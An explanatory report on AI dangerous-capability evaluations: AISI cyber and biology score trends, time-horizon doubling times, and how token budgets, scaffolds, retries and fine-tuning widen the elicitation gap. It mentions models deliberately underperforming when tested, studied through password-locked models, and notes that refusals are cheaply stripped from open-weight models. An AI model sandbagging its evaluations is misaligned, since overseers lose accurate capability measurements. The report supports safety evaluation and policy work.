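# What Rising Scores on Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Show About Offensive AI

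## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and why are they read as a measure of offense?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The tests mainly cover cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and autonomous action, in which a model works through a long task without human direction. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and independent groups such as METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

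People also use the results to judge whether AI is helping attackers more than defenders. They need some figure for the attackers' side, and the test scores are often the only ones available. How well the scores suit this purpose depends on what the tests involve.

### The kinds of test

The simplest evaluation is a question set, in which the tester gives the model a fixed list of questions and marks its answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) includes a question that takes a programmer about three seconds to answer: which of four file names belongs to a shell script? The question sets that test dangerous capabilities are much harder. AISI has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts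 the scores of people with doctorates at roughly 40–50%, a human baseline for the model's score.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model works at a computer to find a string of text, called the flag, that the tester has hidden in a program or file. "It Has Begun", an easy task from the public benchmark Cybench, consists of a malicious script that contains pieces of the flag. The fastest human team solved it in seven minutes. Marking is easy because the tester only has to check whether the model's answer matches the flag.

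A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. For example, a range might simulate a company with a web server, a mail server and a back-office machine, with the last flag in a file that only the bookkeeper can open. One of AISI's ranges has nine flags, each of which takes a sequence of actions to reach, so testers can see how far a model got even if it did not finish.

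Biology evaluations often use long written tasks. The model writes a complete laboratory protocol, which gives step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A harmless equivalent would be a protocol for growing baker's yeast and measuring how fast it multiplies. In AISI's version, a second language model awards up to ten points, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. AISI also checked some of the protocols in a laboratory to find out whether the scores reflect how well the protocols work.

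In tests of autonomous action, the model works on a self-contained task without help. One METR task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person with the right background about nine minutes. AISI also tests models on simplified steps of self-replication (a model copying itself onto other machines), such as buying computing time from a cloud provider.

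The last kind of evaluation, the uplift trial, uses human participants. Some work with a model while a control group has only the internet, and the difference in performance between the groups is the uplift. A harmless trial might have novices plan a routine laboratory procedure under the two conditions.

When a test requires a model to act rather than just answer questions, the score also depends on the tester's set-up. This includes the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps, and the token budget, which caps how much text it can read and write in one attempt. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, and when testers do it badly, the score is too low. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that a pass proves the model has the capability,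 but a failure proves little because better elicitation might have produced a pass. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's performance, and only on tasks like those in the test.

### Why scores stand in for offense

The direct measure of AI-enabled offense would be a count of attacks that succeeded because of AI, but attackers do not publish their results, and victims often disclose attacks late or never. An investigator who uncovers an intrusion can seldom tell what the attacker would have managed without a model. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observed in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that very few direct measurements of actual harm existed.

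Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal credentials or money, shows how hard the outcome data are to interpret. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, which writes fluently, had been available since November 2022. An industry group's count rose until March 2023 and then dropped sharply, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that offered free web domains. Writing the emails may never have been what limited phishing, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, but the counts aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

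The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations, finds strong evidence that criminal and state-sponsored groups now use AI in cyber operations. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, the report leaves open whether this has made attacks more numerous or more severe, because causality is hard to prove. Biological attacks are so rare that there is even less data on them. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that the same review found substantial uncertainty about how much AI's biological capabilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making biological weapons.

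Scores have none of these problems. A tester can produce one within days or weeks of getting a model, repeat the test on the next model and plot both results on one chart. Developers have also built their safety policies around scores. In an "if-then commitment", a company promises to put stated protections in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes these promises as a response to the "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities advance faster than the evidence about their risks. Once a score triggers a company's precautions, people will naturally read it as a measure of danger.

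Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that many research papers present a solved task as direct evidence of risk. Their objection is fair, because risk analysis also needs estimates of how often people will misuse a capability and how much damage follows, and a benchmark provides neither. Still, an AI model that is bad at every part of an attack cannot contribute much to one, so rising scores are a reasonable early sign of offensive potential.

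### From score to harm

For a capability to end in harm through misuse, five things have to hold:

1. The model can do the task.
2. An attacker can get the model.
3. The attacker wants to use it.
4. The attacker completes the whole operation, of which the task is one part.
5. The defenders fail to stop it.

Most scores measure only capability. Question sets, capture-the-flag tasks and long written tasks each test one skill or a few, out of context. A cyber range also partly tests completion, because the model has to join steps together, but it covers the defenders' part only if the testers put working defenses into the network. Autonomy tests are also relevant to completion, because they indicate how much of an operation could run without skilled people. If the concern is a model acting on its own, the chain is shorter, because no attacker has to get the model or want to use it. Uplift trials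 come closest to real use, since they measure what a person achieves with the model's help, but the participants are volunteers on an assigned task.

Access depends first on how the developer releases the model. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can add safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and that the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. Testers examine access separately from capability, by playing the attacker and timing how long they take to get past the safeguards. Capability tests may run on versions of a model without the public safeguards.

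Capability tests don't measure whether attackers want to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list what would attract them: lower costs, the ability to attack many targets at once, less need for expertise, and a better chance of evading defenses. A criminal whose current methods are profitable may see no reason to change.

The defenders' part depends on the target and on the weakness the attacker exploits. It is hardest with a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, because defenders have no patch to install. A model that finds zero-days therefore affects the last link as well as the first, and defenders can use the same skill to find and fix the flaws.

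A few researchers have tried to put numbers on the chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build each of nine attack scenarios from four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

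The earlier pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues shows how a benchmark score enters this product. In its scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large company, installs malicious software and then steals data or money. The researchers assumed a 25% chance that the group would get the software step right without AI. They then showed cybersecurity experts a series of Cybench tasks and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed at that step if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that had mastered the benchmark. The exercise was small, with seven experts answering every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread it. They also told the experts to assume that the attacker already had access to the model.

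Even a model that made the software step certain would only raise the chance from 25% to 100%, which would multiply the expected damage by at most four if nothing else changed. The number of attackers and the number of attempts have no such limit. In the later study, the experts' estimates also varied far more for quantities of that sort than for the probabilities. So experts have to guess how a benchmark score bears on the factors that could matter most.

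### The time horizon

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because a model that scores 60% on an easy test may be less capable than one that scores 10% on a hard test. METR addresses this with the time horizon, which expresses a score as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals are timed on each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR uses the result as the task's length, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timing. The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.

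Next METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a scale of doublings, the formula is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task in human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β is the slope, which governs how quickly success falls away with each doubling of length. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For the 80% horizon one finds the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

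By the formula, an invented model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length would succeed on about 65% of 30-minute tasks and about 35% of two-hour tasks. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes (60 / 2^2.31). The same model therefore has a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability and a 12-minute horizon at 80%. Real models in the original paper by Kwa and colleagues showed a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

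People misread the time horizon in several ways. It measures tasks by how long they take humans, and models usually finish much faster, so it does not show how long a model can keep working. A horizon for one kind of work also does not carry over to another. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software work. METR also cautions that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Two parameters fix the whole curve, so a model that improves on long tasks can flatten the curve and get a lower 80% horizon, even though it is no worse at short tasks.

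The smooth curve also hides how unevenly difficulty rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equal in difficulty for AI models. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI applies METR's method to its own cyber tasks, which makes the measure more relevant to offense, but it relies on expert estimates of task length instead of timed attempts.

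How reliable a model must be to help an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. The invented model would succeed on about one in seven eight-hour tasks, which might suit someone who can retry easily and unnoticed. But retrying helps less than one might expect from that success rate, because some tasks defeat a model every time. On tasks roughly as long as its horizon, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An intruder whose first clumsy move would alert the target needs reliability far above 80%, which METR's current tasks can't measure well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than its entire suite now contains.

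## How fast are the scores that governments publish rising?

Most of what governments have published on the pace of progress comes from AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, the newest from October 2025. Before then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The series is useful because a single tester measured successive models in much the same way, normally running each task ten times per model. The models are also unlikely to have been trained on the answers to the biology and chemistry questions, because those questions are private.

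### Cyber scores

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. Technical non-expert tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who has technical skills but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of security work, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks at least ten. The labels are approximate, since a summary in the same report lists the apprentice level as under one year.

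In late 2023 models succeeded on apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. By the third quarter of 2025 the best models averaged about 50%. Most of the rise came late. Charts in AISI's report show that the average passed 20% only in the last quarter of 2024, so the score took about a year to gain its first 11 points or so and then gained another 30 in about nine months.

A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025, a milestone that requires only one success on one task. In spring 2026, according to the news aggregator gentic.news, AISI measured 71.4% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks and the token budget may differ from those of 2025, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much scores rose.

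### Biology and chemistry scores

The models passed human experts earlier in biology and chemistry than in cyber. AISI's experts had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. They scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. In 2022 the models' biology scores were about 40% lower than the experts'. A model first beat the experts in biology in the first quarter of 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter. By late 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts'.

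These figures are relative to a baseline, so they sound more dramatic than the absolute scores. A score 60% above a baseline of 38% is about 61% of the available marks, up from about 23% in 2022. That is a large improvement, but the model still misses more than a third of the marks.

AISI reports separate scores for troubleshooting questions, which describe a problem in an experiment and ask for advice. Experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did. The best scores were roughly 83%, almost 90% above the experts' 44%. Another set of questions adds images, such as a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish, and imitates the way a novice would ask for help. On two of its three task types, a model outscored the experts for the first time in the second quarter of 2025.

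Neither series can keep rising at this rate. A perfect score in biology troubleshooting would be 127% above the experts, so a model already 90% above them has little room left. If the line flattens in a later edition, the cause may be the test's ceiling rather than slower progress. The marking is also somewhat uncertain, because AISI uses language models to grade the troubleshooting answers and is still working on ways to validate them.

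### The cyber doubling time and its revisions

A time horizon has no fixed ceiling, because testers can always add longer tasks. To measure the pace of progress, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their cyber horizons:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months.

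The Trends Report shows the 50% horizon rising from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true pace could be faster. Its internal estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon, from November 2025, was also eight months.

In February 2026 AISI estimated a much shorter doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, when reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer) appeared. By the time AISI published this estimate three months later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both the eight-month trend and the 4.7-month trend. AISI was unsure whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

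Projections depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. After two more years of growth, the horizon would be about two hours if the doubling time were eight months, and about nine hours if it were 4.7 months.

The revision may be partly due to the starting date. The chart behind the eight-month figure begins with models from early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate leaves out everything before late 2024. In an independent study, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019, but 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's two figures could likewise describe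 a single speed-up that began around the end of 2024, so they don't show that progress suddenly accelerated between November 2025 and February 2026.

| Estimate | Models counted | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Trends Report | from early 2023 | 50% | about 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | from late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | from late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
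| Lyptus Research | from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The METR row leaves out Mythos Preview. AISI gets a doubling time of four months when it includes that model. Three sets of tasks gave similar results, which makes it less likely that a quirk of AISI's own tasks produced the trend. But the results are only partly independent, because all three testers used METR's method and tested many of the same models.

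### How firm is the 4.7-month estimate?

AISI fitted the curve to a small number of models, so it checked whether any one of them was responsible for the result. It left out each model in turn and refitted the curve, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single model, but the check can't detect an error that affects all the models at once. The most likely source of such an error is the length AISI assigns to each task.

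By May 2026 AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and still used experts' estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates could put the true doubling time outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. At 4.7 months each, three doublings fit into the roughly 14 months from late 2024 to February 2026. If the experts judged the easier tasks correctly but overestimated the harder ones by a factor of two, one of those doublings would come from the overestimate, and the true doubling time would be about seven months. If they instead underestimated the harder tasks by a factor of two, there would have been four doublings, and the true doubling time would be 3.5 months.

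Another problem is that AISI has too few long tasks to test the newest models on. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the full set had 70 tasks in July 2026.) AISI also has only a few human timings for these six tasks. A different selection of long tasks could have been easier or harder for AI models, which would have made the horizons longer or shorter.

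Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. A time horizon depends on where a model starts to fail, and these results contain hardly any failures on long tasks. AISI calculates its margins of error by drawing 1,000 random samples from its tasks and attempts and estimating the horizon from each. Because there were so few failures to sample, the upper limits for these two models came out very high. The results are good evidence that both models beat the earlier trends, but they don't show by how much.

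AISI kept the token cap so that it could compare old and new models, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what newer models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, gives further horizons. With 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the trend for models from the preceding year is about 60% steeper, and the horizon at the frontier rises from roughly two hours to 14. Fourteen hours is longer than the longest task AISI had in May, so this figure is probably an extrapolation too.

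### What the pooled charts hide

The Trends Report doesn't name models or companies, because AISI wanted to illustrate broad trends, not rank developers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the same company led throughout or how far behind the others were. This matters for judging offensive potential because if only one company has a model at the top level, its decisions about release and safeguards largely determine who can use that capability, but if five companies are close together, an attacker can go to whichever has the weakest protections. The best cyber and biology scores may also come from different models.

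Many of the charts use a best-so-far line, which rises when a new model beats the record and otherwise stays level. It can never fall, even if most new models are worse than the ones before them. Luck can also push it up. If ten equally capable models were each tested with an independent random error of about five percentage points, the best score would be about eight points above their true ability on average, and the line would show a gain without any real progress. An effect of that size could explain a small step, but not a rise from under 9% to about 50%. AISI warns readers not to read too much into small differences.

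The averages also don't show which tasks improved. AISI averages the success rates of individual tasks, so a result of 50% could mean that a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, or that it solves every task on half its attempts. In its later work on token budgets, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check whether the gains came in the skills that would matter most to an attacker.

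AISI's dating of models could instead make the rise look slower than it was. AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later, updated version, so those early points may be too high for their dates. Updates can have a large effect. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had produced stronger cyber results than the version it had tested weeks earlier.

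AISI states that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast" and calls the exponential curve an imperfect model, not a fixed law. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the findings are not an assessment of real-world AI risks today. However, the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists informing policy decisions among the report's uses. Policymakers have to plan ahead, so some will extend the curves despite the warning. They would do better to use a range of doubling times than the latest single figure, because AISI nearly halved its own estimate within three months.

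### Other institutes and newer results

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mostly publishes assessments of individual models. In July 2026 the two bodies released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to AISI's summary, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. (In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentioned a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be CAISI under a new name.) AISI also publishes many assessments of individual models. Unlike the Trends Report, these name the model, but their tasks and token budgets can change from one report to the next, which makes it hard to build a trend from them. National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,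 Evaluation and Science, which has run joint testing exercises and worked on common standards of good practice.

The UK government announced in December 2025 that the Trends Report would become a regular publication. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of posts did not include a second edition, and its most recent cyber horizons appear to be those from mid-2026.

Newer evidence comes from individual tests. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months preparing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI described progress since April as striking and saw no evidence that the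 acceleration would slow. The result supports the claim of rapid progress, but one range isn't enough to estimate a doubling time. In May, AISI had left its ranges out of the horizon estimates because it had only two.

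## How much more could a determined attacker get out of a model than the test did?

All these scores are lower bounds. A pass proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only reflect the tester's set-up, so an attacker may get more out of the same model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what a determined user could get from the same model. Nobody can measure it directly without seeing attackers' best work, so researchers estimate it by improving one part of their set-up and recording how much the score changes.

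### When a failed test limits the risk

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains the same idea more fully. A red team stands in for the real attackers and tries to get dangerous performance out of the model. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result is an upper limit on theirs. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, and they can read the same published research.

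Evaluators only need to match attackers, not out-perform them. A weaker tester could still set an upper limit on what attackers could get out of a model by adding a safety margin to the score, but the margin would have to be very large. In Meta's original CyberSecEval 2 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of memory flaws. Google's Project Zero then built a new scaffold, Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

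Attackers also have more time. A tester may have a model for days or weeks before release, while attackers can work on it for months afterwards with tools that did not exist during the test. Redwood Research concedes that no red team can match the whole machine-learning research community, and proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. Retesting works only while the developer can still restrict the model if a later test finds dangerous capabilities.

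Whether a test result puts an upper limit on the risk therefore depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to get more out of a model than amateurs would, but perhaps not more than states would. They add that a skilled attacker has little reason to work on a model that is no better than the attacker's own staff, unless it makes attacks much cheaper. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests relating elicitation to different kinds of attacker, according to their technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford. It also calls for a baseline, a pilot, separate tasks for tuning and scoring, and reporting of techniques that failed.

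### The token budget

The best-measured part of the gap comes from the token budget. If a tester records how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, the result is a curve instead of a single score:

S(B) = attempts that succeeded within B tokens / all attempts

If the curve is still rising when the test stops, a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind AISI's budget study, calculate how steep the curve is at the cap:

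g = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

McFadyen and colleagues treat a model's success rate as nearly flat if it rises by less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. For comparison, a hypothetical model that solves 57% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 60% within 50 million is improving by 3 / log₁₀(2), or about ten percentage points, for every tenfold increase.

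AISI first reported the effect in March 2026, after it ran its own tasks and the security firm Irregular ran a separate set, both with large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones.

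An attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Such sums would not deter a criminal, who pays only for attempts on the targets that matter. A tester has to pay for the whole set of tasks, and at $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks with ten models would cost about $35,500.

In the later budget study, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the frontier's 80% horizon from two hours to 14. That is about seven times the horizon for 20 times the tokens, or an extra 57% for each doubling of the budget. Another recent model's horizon rose about sixfold, from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

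A low token cap affects long tasks most, because an agent needs more tokens for work that takes people longer. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Token use varies widely between tasks of similar length, and Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. But on The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million.

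The token cap also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose raising the cap lengthens an old model's horizon from 20 minutes to one hour, and a new model's from two hours to 14. The new model's horizon is then six times as long as the old model's at the low cap and 14 times as long at the high cap, so the trend between them is steeper. The same effect made AISI's trend about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

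A trend that is 60% steeper has a doubling time about 63% as long (1/1.6). The 60% figure and AISI's 4.7-month estimate cover different periods, so combining them to get a doubling time of just under three months would be unreliable. The 4.7-month estimate covers models from late 2024 to February 2026, while the 60% comes from models released in the year before the mid-2026 study. The newer models may have had a different doubling time even at the low cap, and the older models in the first group would probably have gained less from a higher cap.

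### The scaffold

AISI's own scaffold has also held scores down. For its Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, changing the instructions, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. AISI reports that the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points at the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. In a separate comparison, AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimized one needed.

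These gains overlap with those from a larger budget, so adding the two together would overstate the total. A good scaffold works partly by wasting fewer tokens, and a larger budget partly makes up for a wasteful scaffold. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation techniques gave models the same improvement as five to twenty times the training compute would have.

Outsiders have sometimes found much larger gains than AISI did. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) recount that GPT-4o had a reported success rate of up to 40% on a benchmark of school-level hacking tasks, and that another team raised the benchmark's success rate to 92% in five weeks. Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI, wanted to know whether an open contest would draw more capability out of AI than a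 single team could.

In March 2025 Palisade invited developers of AI agents to a competition with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. It had set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half, based on tests of its own agent. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, while Palisade's original agent solved 14. One entrant with 19 solutions had spent about 500 hours on a scaffold, and another had spent only 17 hours. A third entry with 19 was an off-the-shelf coding assistant that Palisade had only prompted for the contest.

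A week later, some of the same teams entered a harder competition in which about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required the agent to interact with other machines. Palisade's version of the coding assistant was not built to do this and solved five challenges, while the 500-hour agent solved 20. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have measured AI's success rate as 8% instead of 32%. Teams could use different models, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

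An open contest can also miss good elicitation. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted. Another such start-up entered without an invitation and finished first among the AI teams in both events.

Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised success by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold in late 2024, but this advantage had shrunk by late 2025. AISI could not tell whether newer models needed less help, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not caught up yet.

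### Repeated attempts and fine-tuning

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If a tester runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With three successes in 12 runs, one attempt has a 25% chance. Four attempts have a chance of 1 − 126/495, or about 75%.

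In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could gain from repetition and other cheap improvements. They used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and limited the attacker to eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The model solved 58% of 36 school-level hacking tasks in a single attempt. In the best method, the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. This raised its success rate to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

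Frontier models already solve most tasks this easy, so the percentage would not apply to them. But the method needed no expert help and very little money, so even a low-skilled attacker could use something like it.

Trial and error requires a target that the attacker can reset. An attacker analyzing a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a hundred times without consequence. But a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and failed attempts on a monitored network may alert its owner. Wei and colleagues conclude that attackers facing such targets have to make their improvements beforehand, on a replica or on similar tasks.

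One way an attacker could get more out of a model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 33 successful runs it had produced itself. The fine-tuned model beat the original on tasks outside the training set, whether it had one attempt or several. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

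In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow subject area. When the researchers could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. They caution that an artificial lock may differ from the natural reasons a model underperforms.

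Neither study measures how much fine-tuning would raise a frontier model's score on expert tasks, so this part of the gap is the hardest to estimate. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, and neither can most attackers unless the model is open-weight or stolen. A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test, although AISI had detected no such case in its test runs by late 2025.

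### Later versions and human partners

A score can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same, because developers keep training the model and release new checkpoints, or saved versions. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later one completed it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain that difference. But the later checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, so it was probably more capable than the first.

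Real attackers may also work alongside the model, which most automated tests leave out. The evidence is mixed on whether a person and a model together do better than the model alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges. The study also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96. Many participants wrote vague prompts or left out details that the model needed.

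The assistant offered a range of models, while the agents all used Anthropic's, so the people may not account for the whole difference. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result in biology. Novices with access to models worked on computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours. They did much better than novices without them and beat experts on several tests, but the models alone often outperformed them.

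For an unskilled user, then, the model's score alone may overstate what the user and model can do together. This could be different for experts, since Tang and colleagues found that people could manage some challenges that were hard for agents, and vice versa. They propose letting an agent do most of the work while a person occasionally checks and redirects it. A skilled attacker who worked this way might score higher than either the attacker or the agent would alone, but the contest did not measure by how much.

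### Where the gains level off

A larger budget doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues also raised the budgets on five benchmarks outside cyber, with six models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
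| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

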